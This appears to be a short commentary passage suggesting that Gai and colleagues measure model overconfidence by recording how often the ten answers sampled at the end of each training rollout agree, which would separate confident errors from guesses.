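Gai and colleagues could measure overconfidence with a small change to their training runs. They already sample ten answers at the end of each rollout but record only how many are correct, so ten identical wrong answers and ten different wrong answers both score zero. If they also recorded how often the ten answers agreed, as they did on the four benchmarks, they could tell a confident error from a guess.
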